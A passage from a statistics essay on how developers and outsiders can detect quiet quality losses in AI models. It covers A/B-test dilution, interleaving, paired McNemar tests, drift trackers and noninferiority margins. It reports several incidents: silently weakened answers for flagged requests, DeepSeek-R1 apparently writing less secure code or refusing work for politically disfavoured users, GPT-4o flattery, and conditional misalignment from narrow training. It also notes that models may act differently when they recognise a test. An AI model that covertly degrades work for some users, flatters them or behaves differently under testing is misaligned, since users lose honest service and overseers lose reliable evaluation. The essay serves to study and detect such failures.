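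By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about hacking or biology did. It warned that the new classifiers would flag more harmless requests.

People learned of the policy by reading the document. Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, credits a reader named Jonathon Ready with pointing out the passage. The limits were hidden for only a few days, too short a time to tell whether feedback would eventually have exposed them.

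The limits were in place from the first day, so users also had no unrestricted Fable 5 to compare against. A weakened Fable 5 may still have been better than Opus 4.8, in which case the affected users would have been happier than the month before. Even an openly announced switch can be hard to notice in the answers. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and wrote that the work was so good they wouldn't have known without the notice.

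### Dilution

Suppose that a developer did have an unrestricted version to compare with, and that users noticed the difference. If a share f of answers gets worse and the thumbs-down rate on those answers rises by d, the overall rate changes from p to

(1 − f)p + f(p + d) = p + fd

The average therefore rises by only f × d. This shrinking of the effect is called dilution. Substituting fd for the difference in the rule of 16 gives

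n ≈ 16σ²/(fd)²

For Fable 5, f is 0.0003. If the limits had tripled the thumbs-down rate on affected requests, from 10% to 30%, the overall rate would have risen by 0.006 percentage points. Detecting that rise would take 400 million ratings per arm. If users rate one answer in a hundred, each arm would have to serve 40 billion answers. Even a service with ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day would need about a month to collect enough ratings for both arms.

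A test that used only the affected requests would need about 60 ratings per arm. (The variance is 0.09 in one arm and 0.21 in the other, so σ² is their average, 0.15.) Collecting those 60 takes more than 60 ratings overall, since most ratings concern other requests, but the saving is still enormous:

| Share of answers affected | Ratings per arm, using the overall average | Ratings per arm, to collect 60 on affected answers |
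|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,600 | 600 |
| 1% | 360,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 36 million | 60,000 |
| 0.03% | 400 million | 200,000 |

Ratings unaffected by the loss only add noise to its measurement. *Zero to Hero*, a 2021 Airbnb paper by Deng, Kanai and colleagues, gives a rough rule that leaving out unaffected people reduces the variance by a factor of 1/f, where f is the share of people affected. If a change reaches 5% of users, the variance falls about twentyfold.

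Developers' pre-release tests may contain almost no affected requests. Anthropic used A/B tests to study the emotional tone of Fable 5's replies, with 40,000 conversations per model in its chat service and another 40,000 in Claude Code. If 0.03% of conversations were affected, each set would contain about 12 affected conversations. The tool that summarised the conversations also hides groups below a minimum size to protect users' privacy.

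Weakened requests would make up a much larger share of an affected customer's requests than of Claude's overall traffic. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of that traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been weakened. Under the same assumptions, their thumbs-down rate would rise by six percentage points, which takes about 500 ratings per arm to detect. If they were heavy users making up 1% of traffic, only 3% of their requests would have been weakened, and detecting the change would take 40,000 ratings per arm.

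### The cost of searching

A developer who doesn't know which requests got worse can divide the ratings into slices, for example by topic, language or customer, and test each slice separately. But testing many slices produces false alarms by chance. With 1,000 slices and the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will show a significant difference even if the two versions of the model are identical, and roughly 25 of those will look like losses.

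*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of political censorship in language models, gives an example. A first test with eight prompts suggested that many models, including some from outside China, treated topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party differently. But with so few prompts, a single changed answer moved a model's score by 12.5 points. With 32 prompts, the effect appeared mainly in models from Chinese companies, and nearly all the Western frontier models did not show it.

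The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 slices, 5% becomes 0.005%, and a difference must exceed 4.06 standard errors instead of 1.96. To reach 80% power, the true difference must be 4.06 + 0.84 = 4.90 standard errors instead of 2.80. The required sample grows by

(4.90/2.80)² ≈ 3.1

so the affected slice needs about 180 ratings per arm instead of 60. With 0.03% of answers affected, that means 600,000 ratings per arm in total, still far fewer than 400 million. Even a million slices would raise the factor only to about five, but most of those slices would contain too few ratings to test.

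The developer could also retest only the slices that looked worse, using new data. On average, fewer than one of the 25 false losses would be significant again. With 60 ratings per arm in each round, a real loss would be significant in both rounds about 64% of the time.

### Choosing slices and finding a comparison

Searching many slices is therefore practical if one of them matches the affected requests. Otherwise, unaffected requests dilute the loss. Suppose a software development slice makes up 20% of traffic and includes all the weakened requests. Only 0.15% of the slice is affected, so the test needs 16 million ratings from it, or 80 million overall. A machine learning slice that also included all the weakened requests but covered only 1% of traffic would reduce the total to four million. In general, the total is proportional to the slice's share of traffic.

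Some losses depend on technical conditions rather than topic. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and the routing bug of August 2025 depended on which server answered. Dividing conversations by topic would not have revealed either bug. A developer could also divide them by server, software version and session length, but only if it thinks to check those factors.

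One way to avoid guessing is to keep only the cases where the two versions produce different outputs. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) notes that this increases precision, but finding every such case takes a lot of resources. Another drawback for language models is that they usually choose their words partly at random, so even two identical versions will give different answers to most requests.

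The developer also needs to compare a slice's ratings with those from an unaffected group. If 30% of rated answers about AI chips get a thumbs-down, the model may be underperforming or the questions may be hard. Telling which requires ratings of similar requests answered by an unrestricted version. For Fable 5, Anthropic could have run its classifier in both arms of an A/B test, weakened the answers in only one, and compared the ratings of flagged requests. But that would have given the full model to some of the people Anthropic was trying to stop.

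Deng, Kanai and colleagues offer a partial solution for cases where the developer knows who was affected in the test arm but not who would have been affected in the control arm. Unaffected people in the test arm should behave like similar people in the control arm, so any difference between those two groups is noise, and the method uses that difference to remove noise from the overall estimate. In one real experiment this reduced the variance by a factor of 60. But a developer looking for an unknown fault doesn't know who was affected in either arm. Experimenters may then have to include everyone and accept the dilution, according to *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024).

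The loss can also change which requests end up in the slice. If weakened answers make people ask again, the test arm's slice will contain more requests, many of them from the most frustrated users. Comparing the number of requests and users in each arm can expose this. Other effects fall outside the slice. A programmer who gets bad advice about AI training, for example, may stop using the model for other tasks too. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes capturing such effects by counting all of an affected user's later activity, including days when the user doesn't encounter the change.

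Outsiders can use other models as a comparison group. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and several others. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from the rest on those questions, but not on 100 questions about American politics. A copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon showed no such difference on the Chinese topics. The comparison models were mostly Western, and a different group could have given different results, according to the study.

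### Does DeepSeek write worse code for Tibet?

A tester can also write the requests, keeping the task the same and changing only the topic. The security company CrowdStrike did this with DeepSeek-R1 and found signs that the model wrote less secure code for customers that the Chinese government might dislike.

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the model's standing instructions. In one version, the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, for 250 responses per version. It ran the downloadable model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results. A language model then judged whether the code was vulnerable, with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also scored.

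The share of code that was vulnerable rose from 19% without any added phrases to 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

The Tibet result is weaker than it looks. If the baseline also uses 250 responses, and all responses are independent, the 8.2-point difference is about 2.2 standard errors. That would be significant in a single test, but among 120 comparisons about six should pass the 5% threshold by chance. A Bonferroni correction would require about 3.5 standard errors. CrowdStrike mentions no such correction and gives no p-values. But using the same 50 tasks throughout makes the comparison more precise than this calculation assumes. A sceptic of Chinese AI would also have named the phrases CrowdStrike singles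 out in advance, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

The choice of baseline matters too, because the Tibet prompt added both a place and an industrial control system. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported that, in early results, 22.8% of DeepSeek's code for industrial control systems was flawed, rising to 42.1% when the customer was Islamic State. If both reports counted flaws the same way, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points, little more than one standard error.

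CrowdStrike also tested Western models. Lawfare gives a baseline of 16% for one of them, but CrowdStrike did not publish the Western models' rates with the political phrases, so it is unclear whether their code also got worse.

The refusals are clearer evidence that DeepSeek-R1 treated some customers differently. It refused 45% of the requests for code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the code in detail in its reasoning, while Western models almost always complied. Newer DeepSeek models also refuse by topic. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving factual claims critical of China. A few dozen prompts are enough to detect a difference this large, and users who are refused at least know that they were.

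A small team tried and failed to reproduce the drop in code quality. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes testing two of the political phrases and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each, and then on 282 samples from a standard security test. Neither experiment showed a noticeable difference. But with 100 responses per condition, the first would have detected a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 28% of the time. The team's judge also rated about 85% of the code vulnerable even without a political phrase, which left little room for an increase, and it was evidently measuring something different from CrowdStrike's judge. The team warned that its method might explain the failure.

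Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, used better controls to study a related question, whether models write less secure code for industries such as healthcare or nuclear power. They corrected for testing eight industries, included prompts that changed only the vocabulary, and added two ordinary industries as a placebo. The security of the code didn't differ significantly between any of the eight industries and neutral prompts. But each comparison had only about 240 programs per side, so if one industry had suffered a loss as large as the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet, the corrected test would have detected it only about a third of the time. The scanners used to find flaws also missed some. Human reviewers checked 90 programs from categories where the scanners had found nothing and judged 24 of them vulnerable.

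The cause of the DeepSeek result, if it is real, is also disputed. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* mentions two possible explanations, that the model was instructed to give some groups worse answers or that its training data contained less good code from places like Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line led it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected the code it writes.

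*Conditional misalignment* (2026) makes that kind of side effect more plausible. In its experiments, models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations, including a later DeepSeek model, seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave more harmful answers when their instructions mentioned coding. Narrow training can therefore cause bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, though the paper doesn't show that political training makes code less secure.

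User ratings would have been very unlikely to settle any of this. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 came from an affected group, the loss was as large as CrowdStrike reported, and users gave a thumbs-down to every vulnerable program and no others. Detecting the loss in the overall average would take about 37 billion ratings per arm, while a deliberate test of one phrase would need about 420 responses per version. With real users, the loss would be even harder to detect, because few of them would notice the flaws.

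## How much more can comparisons on the same tasks detect?

CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 the same 50 tasks with every phrase. A paired comparison like this tests two versions on the same task or with the same user. Some tasks are harder than others and some users are harder to please, but pairing keeps most of that variation out of the result.

### Worse search results on arXiv

A search engine can run a paired comparison on its users without asking them anything. Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims showed this in 2008 by deliberately worsening the search rankings on arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (Sirotkin, 2012) describes and criticises the experiment.

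The team built two sets of three rankings. In the first set, the best ranking matched a query against several parts of each paper's record, including the title, abstract and full text. The middle ranking gave no extra weight to matches in fields such as the title and abstract, and the worst shuffled the middle ranking's top 11 results. The second set used the same best ranking, but its middle ranking swapped two of the results in positions 2 to 6 with two from positions 7 to 11, and its worst swapped four.

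At first each user saw one ranking, as in an A/B test. The team recorded eight measures of usage, such as clicks per search and the share of searches without a click, and used each measure to make six comparisons between a better and a worse ranking. Of the 48 comparisons, only ten showed a significant difference in the expected direction. Fourteen showed a difference in the opposite direction, and one of those was significant.

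The sample was small, about 1,400 users by Sirotkin's estimate from the published graphs. With the good ranking, 68% to 70% of searches ended without a click. Even if each ranking had received 1,400 independent searches, the test could have reliably detected only a change of about five percentage points or more in that share. A much larger test might have found differences that this one missed.

The team then mixed results from different rankings in a single list and counted the clicks on each ranking's results. This time the better ranking won every comparison, and more than 80% of the differences were significant.

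Sirotkin doubts that the rankings differed as much as the team believed, since the team relied largely on its own impression. If the tenth result is usually about as useful as the first, shuffling the results does little harm. In the second set the top result never moved, so people looking for one particular paper would often have found it in the same place. The team also had to guess whether a worse ranking would raise or lower each measure. It expected fewer clicks per search because fewer results would be relevant, but its prediction for another measure assumed that people would need more clicks.

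Small differences in quality could explain why the usage measures failed, but not why clicks in the mixed lists consistently favoured the ranking the team expected to win. The rankings must have differed in some way that users responded to, and Sirotkin suggests that this may have been appearance. The good ranking favoured papers with the search terms in the title, and such titles may attract clicks whether or not the paper is useful.

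### How interleaving works

Mixing two rankings this way is called interleaving. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, compare one version of it to two captains picking teams. A coin toss decides which ranking picks first. That ranking adds its top result to the list, and the other adds its highest result that isn't already there. Each later pair of picks starts with another coin toss. The user sees an ordinary list, and each click counts for the ranking that picked the result. The ranking with more clicked results wins that search, and ties are excluded from the analysis.

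Researchers tested interleaving on a commercial search engine, using five pairs of rankings from its normal development. Each experiment collected about 220,000 searches with clicks. Trained judges had also rated the results for about 12,000 real queries. For very small differences in quality, interleaving with 50,000 searches was about as reliable as 5,000 judged queries. The two methods tended to agree on which ranking was better, which makes it less likely that interleaving mainly rewards attractive titles.

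One of the five changes greatly improved results for a few rare queries and slightly worsened them for many common ones, according to one of the standard scores. Small samples of judged queries usually missed the rare queries, so the better ranking scored lower. It scored higher only in large samples. A sample therefore still has to include the queries that a change affects, even when both versions are compared on the same queries.

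Iizuka, Morita and Kato (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons*, cite experiments in which interleaving was 10 to 100 times as efficient as A/B testing. Their explanation is that people often stop looking once they find a good result, so in a mixed list the better ranking takes clicks that the worse one would have received if shown alone.

This effect can be large. Suppose that 50% of ranking A's results and 40% of ranking B's are relevant, and that people click every relevant result they look at. Suppose also that the chance of looking at a result is 1/(10R + 1), where R is the share of relevant results in the better ranking on the page. The formula comes from Iizuka and colleagues, but the numbers are assumptions. In an A/B test, people look at one in six of A's results and one in five of B's, because B's users search for longer. They click 8.3% of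 A's results and 8.0% of B's. In a mixed list, they look at one in six results from either ranking, and click 8.3% of A's and 6.7% of B's. The gap between A and B is five times as large in the mixed list, so interleaving needs only about 1/25 as many searches to detect it.

In this model, the advantage disappears if people look through the list regardless of what they find. But the model leaves out differences in how readily real users click. Interleaving tests both rankings on the same person, so some advantage would probably remain.

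### Counting only the answers that changed

A chatbot gives one answer rather than a list, so a developer can't interleave two models in the same way, but it can give both models the same questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) do this in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, using a test based on one that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

Both versions answer the same N questions, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. A question is a loss if only the old version got it right and a gain if only the new version did. Let b be the number of losses and c the number of gains. Questions that both got right or both got wrong don't help show which version is better, so the test drops them, much as interleaving drops ties. If the versions are equally good, each remaining question is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so b should look like the number of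 heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

In one of the paper's experiments, the new version had 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains on 25,282 questions. If losses and gains were equally likely, we would expect 1,141.5 losses among these 2,283 changes, with a standard deviation of about 24. The actual number is more than four standard deviations higher, which would happen by chance about once in 60,000 tests. Yet accuracy had fallen by only (1,241 − 1,042)/25,282, or 0.79 percentage points.

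The test gains its sensitivity from a smaller variance. With separate questions for each version, the difference in accuracy has a variance of 2γ(1 − γ)/N, where γ is the accuracy. With the same questions, the variance is p/N, where p is the share of questions that flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right. (This holds exactly when the versions are equally good and almost exactly when the loss is small.) The power to detect a loss δ is

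power = 1 − Φ(t_α − δ√(N/p))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and t_α is the threshold for significance. Kübler and colleagues look only for losses, so they use a one-sided 5% test with a threshold of 1.645 instead of 1.96. For 80% power, δ√(N/p) must equal 1.645 + 0.84, or about 2.49, which gives

N ≈ 6.2p/δ²

If 10% of questions flip and accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points from about 50%, the test needs about 69,000 questions. If only 4% flipped, 27,000 would be enough. With separate questions for each version, the same one-sided test would need about 343,000 per version, five times the 69,000 needed when 10% flip.

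Pairing helps less when a model's answers vary at random. If one version is right and the other wrong on 20% of questions, the test needs about 137,000 questions. If every question were a coin toss for both versions, their results would differ on half of them, and pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed.

The same reasoning applies when users compare two answers side by side and can mark them as equal. Suppose the new version loses one more comparison in a hundred than it wins. A two-sided test needs about 7,800 comparisons if users express a preference in only 10% of them, but about 63,000 if they express one in 80%, perhaps because they like one answer's wording or length. An A/B test would need 28,800 ratings across both arms to detect a one-point rise in thumbs-down, so a direct comparison is not always more sensitive than separate ratings.

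### What the paired test found

Kübler and colleagues tried the method on several openly available models. Most of the changes they tested were forms of quantization, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers with fewer bits. They also made changes that in theory should do no harm, such as repeating the test or using different chips. These are some of the results:

| Model and change | Questions that flipped | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
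|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same test repeated | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, different chips | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | Below 0.00000000000001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 4.2% | −0.29 | 0.025 |

The cache holds intermediate values from text the model has already processed. Storing it in 8 bits changed about as many of the small model's results as the 8-bit version in the third row did, but only the cache change produced clearly more losses than gains.

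Even an exact repeat of the test changed some results. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations can vary between runs, which can produce tiny differences. Such a difference may change one word, and every later word depends on it. In the repeated test, 328 of the 331 flips were on mathematics problems.

The paper's claim that its tests can detect losses of 0.3% is based on the 0.29-point loss on the larger model. But a test of that size would detect a true loss of 0.3 points only about two times in three. The evidence for this loss is also moderate, because the paper's main table covers 13 altered models. If none had become worse, chance would still produce at least one p-value as low as 0.025 about 28% of the time. The same change clearly harmed the smaller model, though, which makes a small loss on the larger one more believable.

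Kübler and colleagues also look for losses confined to one subject. They find the benchmark with the most significant drop, then simulate how large the worst drop would be by chance. A version of the small Llama model with 8-bit weights had an unremarkable 577 losses and 549 gains overall, but 17 losses and four gains on a set of difficult science questions. The second test flagged that drop with a p-value of 0.014.

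A developer can save money by dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to flip. The team ran the small model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions. The model answered 5,604 of them either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. Dropping these nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two altered versions of the model produced. The shorter test suits small numerical changes like these. It would be riskier for finding unknown bugs, because a bug might cause wrong answers on dropped questions that the model had always answered correctly.

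### Public trackers

Customers who suspect a model has become worse can check websites that test it every day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro. If the model normally solves half of its tasks, chance alone will move the daily score by up to 1.96 × √(0.25/50), or about 14 percentage points, on 95% of days.

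The tracker publishes the change it needs for statistical significance. Multiplying by 2.80/1.96 gives the minimum detectable effect:

| Tasks | Change needed for significance | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 points | 20 points |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 points | 6.9 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |

A single day's score can therefore reveal only a very large loss. The instruction that made Claude Code too brief in April 2026 lasted four days, long enough for the tracker to run 200 tasks. If the instruction had lowered the score on these tasks by three points, the tracker would have found a significant drop only about 13% of the time.

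The tracker's thresholds treat each task as an independent trial. If it uses the same 50 tasks every day, it could detect smaller changes by comparing each task with its own past results. If the model solves a task with probability q, the result has a variance of q(1 − q), and two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). So if 20% of results differ between two runs of an unchanged model, the average variance is 0.1 instead of 0.25, and the daily margin falls from about 14 points to about 9. The tracker would need enough past runs to estimate how often the model normally solves each task.

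AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection*, which covers more models, reports that on 8 November 2026 it had 75 detectors running across 25 models, one for each model on each set of tests, and that none had fired. This is some evidence against large, lasting drops on those tests, but little can be concluded about small ones without knowing how large a drop each detector could reliably find. The site also compares models with their recent baseline, so it could miss a slow decline that lowers the baseline along with the score.

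### Is it still the same model?

A customer who uses a model through an API may only want to know whether the company still serves the same model. This doesn't require tasks with right answers. The customer can send a set of prompts many times, save the replies, do the same a month later and test whether the mix of replies has changed. If the model is openly available, the customer can also run a copy and compare its replies with the API's.

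The prompts can be short, and the customer can choose ones whose replies shift easily when the model changes. Suppose a model asked to name a colour chooses blue 50% of the time before a change and 60% afterwards. By the rule of 16, about 400 one-word replies from each period are enough to detect the change. The coding evaluation in the earlier example needed about 4,300 attempts per version to detect a three-point fall in quality, and each attempt was a whole programming task.

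But a different answer isn't necessarily a worse one. The 8-bit version of the small Llama model flipped 8.7% of questions, while the original flipped 2.7% when run on different chips. With about 240 questions in each comparison, a customer could tell that the 8-bit version had changed the model more than a switch of chips does. Yet the 8-bit version was no less accurate, so the customer would still have to test whether the change mattered.

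Testing a model's replies can also catch problems that checking which model a company has installed would miss. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of the larger Llama model in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, its accuracy was 18%, compared with 57% for the original. The same 4-bit model did much better in a spot check with different software, so they suspect a bug in vLLM.

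Such a test can still miss intermittent faults. When the Claude routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, only about three of 400 test prompts would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to change the overall mix of replies noticeably.

### What a fixed set of tasks leaves out

All these tests depend on how well the tasks and the scoring represent real use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines the scoring in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix problems in real software projects and automated tests check the result. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and decided whether they would accept them. They could reject a change because it didn't work, broke other code or was badly written. They would have rejected many changes that had passed the automated tests.

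An update could therefore make a model's code harder to maintain without lowering its score. Both versions would pass the automated tests, and McNemar's test excludes tasks that both versions pass. Adding more tasks wouldn't help, but graded scores might, because they can show that one passing answer is better than another. Kübler and colleagues extend their method to graded scores.

The tasks can also be too narrow. A benchmark of short, separate problems would not have exposed the Claude Code bug in idle sessions or the flattery in GPT-4o. A model might also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

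Developers can reduce this problem by drawing tasks from real use, as Radlinski and Craswell did when they sampled their 12,000 queries from a search engine's traffic. A developer of an AI assistant could send a sample of recent requests to both the old and new versions and have reviewers compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The developer would need permission to read the requests, as well as reviewers who can recognise a good answer. This method also works poorly for long conversations, because the user's second message responded to the old version's first answer.

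## How can a developer show that an update is not worse?

A developer who replaces a model with a cheaper one only needs the new model to be about as good. An ordinary A/B test can't show this, because a non-significant result may just mean that the test was too small. Drug researchers faced the same problem once serious diseases had effective treatments. They could no longer ethically give some patients a placebo, so they compared each new drug with an existing one and tried to show that it wasn't much worse.

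The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this method, called noninferiority testing, in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). Researchers first set a noninferiority margin Δ, the largest loss they would accept. The null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by at least Δ. They reject this hypothesis only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference, new minus old, lies above −Δ.

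One of the FDA's examples is reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced the death rate by about 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and by at least 2.1 points after allowing for chance. A new drug had to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points. A trial ruled out a death rate increase that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

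### The burden of proof

An update usually passes an A/B test unless there is evidence that it is worse, but passing a noninferiority test requires evidence that any loss is smaller than the margin. Suppose again that 10% of ratings are thumbs-down, and that the developer would accept a rise of up to one percentage point. The table shows how often an update would pass each test, counting it as passing the A/B test if it is not significantly worse.

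| Ratings per arm | Two points worse: A/B test | Two points worse: noninferiority | Equally good: A/B test | Equally good: noninferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 1% | 97.5% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 0.4% | 97.5% | 11% |
| 14,400 | 0.03% | Almost 0% | 97.5% | 81% |

With 100 ratings per arm, the A/B test nearly always passes the worse version, while the noninferiority test almost never does. But the noninferiority test also blocks most equally good versions, which gives a developer who wants to release an update a reason to collect more data.

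The rule of 16 also gives the sample size here, with the margin in place of the effect. If the versions are equally good, a test with 80% power needs this many observations in each arm:

n ≈ 16σ²/Δ²

If the new version is really worse by d, the denominator of the sample-size formula becomes (Δ − d)². If an update raises the thumbs-down rate by half a point, the developer needs 57,600 ratings per arm to show that the rise is below one point, four times as many as for an update that leaves the rate unchanged.

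Paired comparisons also reduce the number of questions needed to show noninferiority. When both versions answer the same questions and a share p of the results flip, the test needs about 7.8p/Δ² questions, where Δ is the margin. In the Amazon experiments, storing a small Llama model in 8 bits flipped 8.7% of results and raised accuracy by 0.04 points. Assuming that this comparison used the same 25,282 questions as the earlier one, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.32 points to a gain of 0.40. The 8-bit version would pass the test with a margin of half a point, but not with a quarter of a point.

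Some AI researchers already distinguish between finding no detectable effect and showing equivalence. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) set no equivalence margin for one experiment, so it reports intervals that include zero as "no detectable incremental effect, not equivalence". For a later experiment, it set a margin of plus or minus two percentage points in advance.

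*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) ran equivalence tests, which require the whole interval to lie between −Δ and +Δ, on five updates to models that grade essays. None passed. A standard measure of agreement between graders clearly rose after two updates and fell after two others. For the fifth, the interval ran from −0.013 to +0.030, which showed neither a significant change nor equivalence. A developer who only wants to rule out a decline should prefer a noninferiority test, which doesn't fail an update for being better.

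### Did Google show that removing news costs nothing?

When Google hid European news from 1% of users, the confidence interval for the change in search revenue ran from −0.48% to +0.52%. This narrowly rules out a loss of 0.5%, but not a loss of 0.25%. If removing the news had no effect, a test this precise would rule out a 0.5% loss only about half the time. To rule out a 0.25% loss with 80% power, Google would have needed about eight times as many users.

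Liu does not mention a margin fixed in advance. Anyone who has seen the lower bound of −0.48% can choose a margin of 0.5% and declare success, so the result is weaker evidence than if Google had committed to that margin beforehand.

The number of daily users fell by 0.77%, with an interval from −0.97% to −0.58%. This result fails a 0.5% margin but passes a 1% margin, even though the loss is statistically significant. The FDA's guidance includes the same situation, in which a drug is shown to be worse than the old one but is still "noninferior", because the term means only that the drug is not worse by as much as the margin.

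The results for individual countries show how much the burden of proof matters. Search revenue did not change significantly in any of them, but only the Netherlands, with a lower bound of −0.40%, would have stayed within a 0.5% margin. For Greece and Croatia, which Google analysed together, the interval included losses of up to 4.12%.

### How large should the margin be?

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires researchers to fix the margin in advance. If they want to show that a new drug is nearly as good as an old one, they must also explain why patients could accept a loss of that size. Keeping a fixed fraction of the old drug's benefit isn't enough, because losing half of a large benefit may be serious. Researchers also can't widen the margin on the grounds that they expect the new drug to be safer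 or more convenient.

An AI developer can translate the margin into a number of bad answers. On a service that gives ten million answers a day, a margin of half a percentage point allows up to 50,000 extra bad ones. That might be acceptable for recipe suggestions in exchange for much faster replies, but not for questions about drug doses. Anthropic faced such a trade-off when it lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026. It knew that the change slightly reduced intelligence, but "slightly" doesn't specify how large a loss is acceptable, and users minded more than the company had expected.

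A stricter margin requires more ratings, and halving the margin quadruples the number needed. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published drug trials, suggests that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials. The European Medicines Agency advises against picking a margin just because a trial can achieve it. If no feasible trial can rule out an important loss, researchers should admit that they can't show noninferiority.

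*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses a formula to set margins for image-generating models:

Δ = max(κE, c × SE)

Here E is the full benefit of a particular training signal, κ is the fraction of it that a cheaper method may lose, SE is the standard error of a reference model's score, and c is a multiplier, set to 2. The first term resembles the FDA's approach to reteplase. The second could be a problem in other studies, because a noisier evaluation would widen the margin. In this study the second term was too small to matter, and one version of the cheaper method passed even when the margin consisted of that term alone. A still cheaper version passed only if κ was at least 0.396, so it counts as noninferior only if losing about 40% of the benefit is acceptable.

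### Small losses add up

If ten updates each reduce quality by 0.5%, the model keeps 0.995¹⁰, or about 95.1%, of its original quality. Yet each update might have passed a test against the previous version with a 1% margin.

Medical researchers call this bio-creep. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next trial, and so on.

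A larger test doesn't prevent small losses from adding up across updates. With a 1% margin and just enough data for 80% power, an update that loses 0.5% passes about 29% of the time. With four times as much data, it passes 80% of the time, because the test can establish that the loss is below the margin. Better updates can make up for worse ones, but a developer who tests each update only against the previous one may not know the total change in quality.

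The remedy is to compare new versions with a fixed older one as well. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, similarly recommends tying margins at least partly to the original drug's placebo-controlled trials. A direct comparison is also more precise than adding up the results of successive tests. The sum of ten equally sized tests has a standard error √10, or about 3.2, times that of one test, while a single test of the same size comparing the tenth update with the original has the standard error of one test.

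To compare how users react to the old and new versions, the developer has to keep servers running for the old one and give it to some users, who miss out on any improvements. If the same people stay on it for a year, the least satisfied may leave, which would make the old version look better than it is. Bringing it back briefly for a new random group would avoid this. Storing the old model and running both versions on a fresh sample of tasks is cheaper still, but it won't measure how users react.

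The comparison is also useful only if the older version performs well. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that little can be learned from comparing two treatments if neither has good evidence behind it. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was already sycophantic, so an update that proved noninferior to it could still have flattered users too much.

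### Could the test have found a real loss?

Two drugs can produce the same results in a trial because both work or because neither does. Since 1985, FDA rules have therefore required researchers who claim that two drugs are similar to assess whether their trial could have detected a difference. A trial may lack this ability, called assay sensitivity, even when the drug works. The largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin after a heart attack found no benefit, although the other trials favoured the drug.

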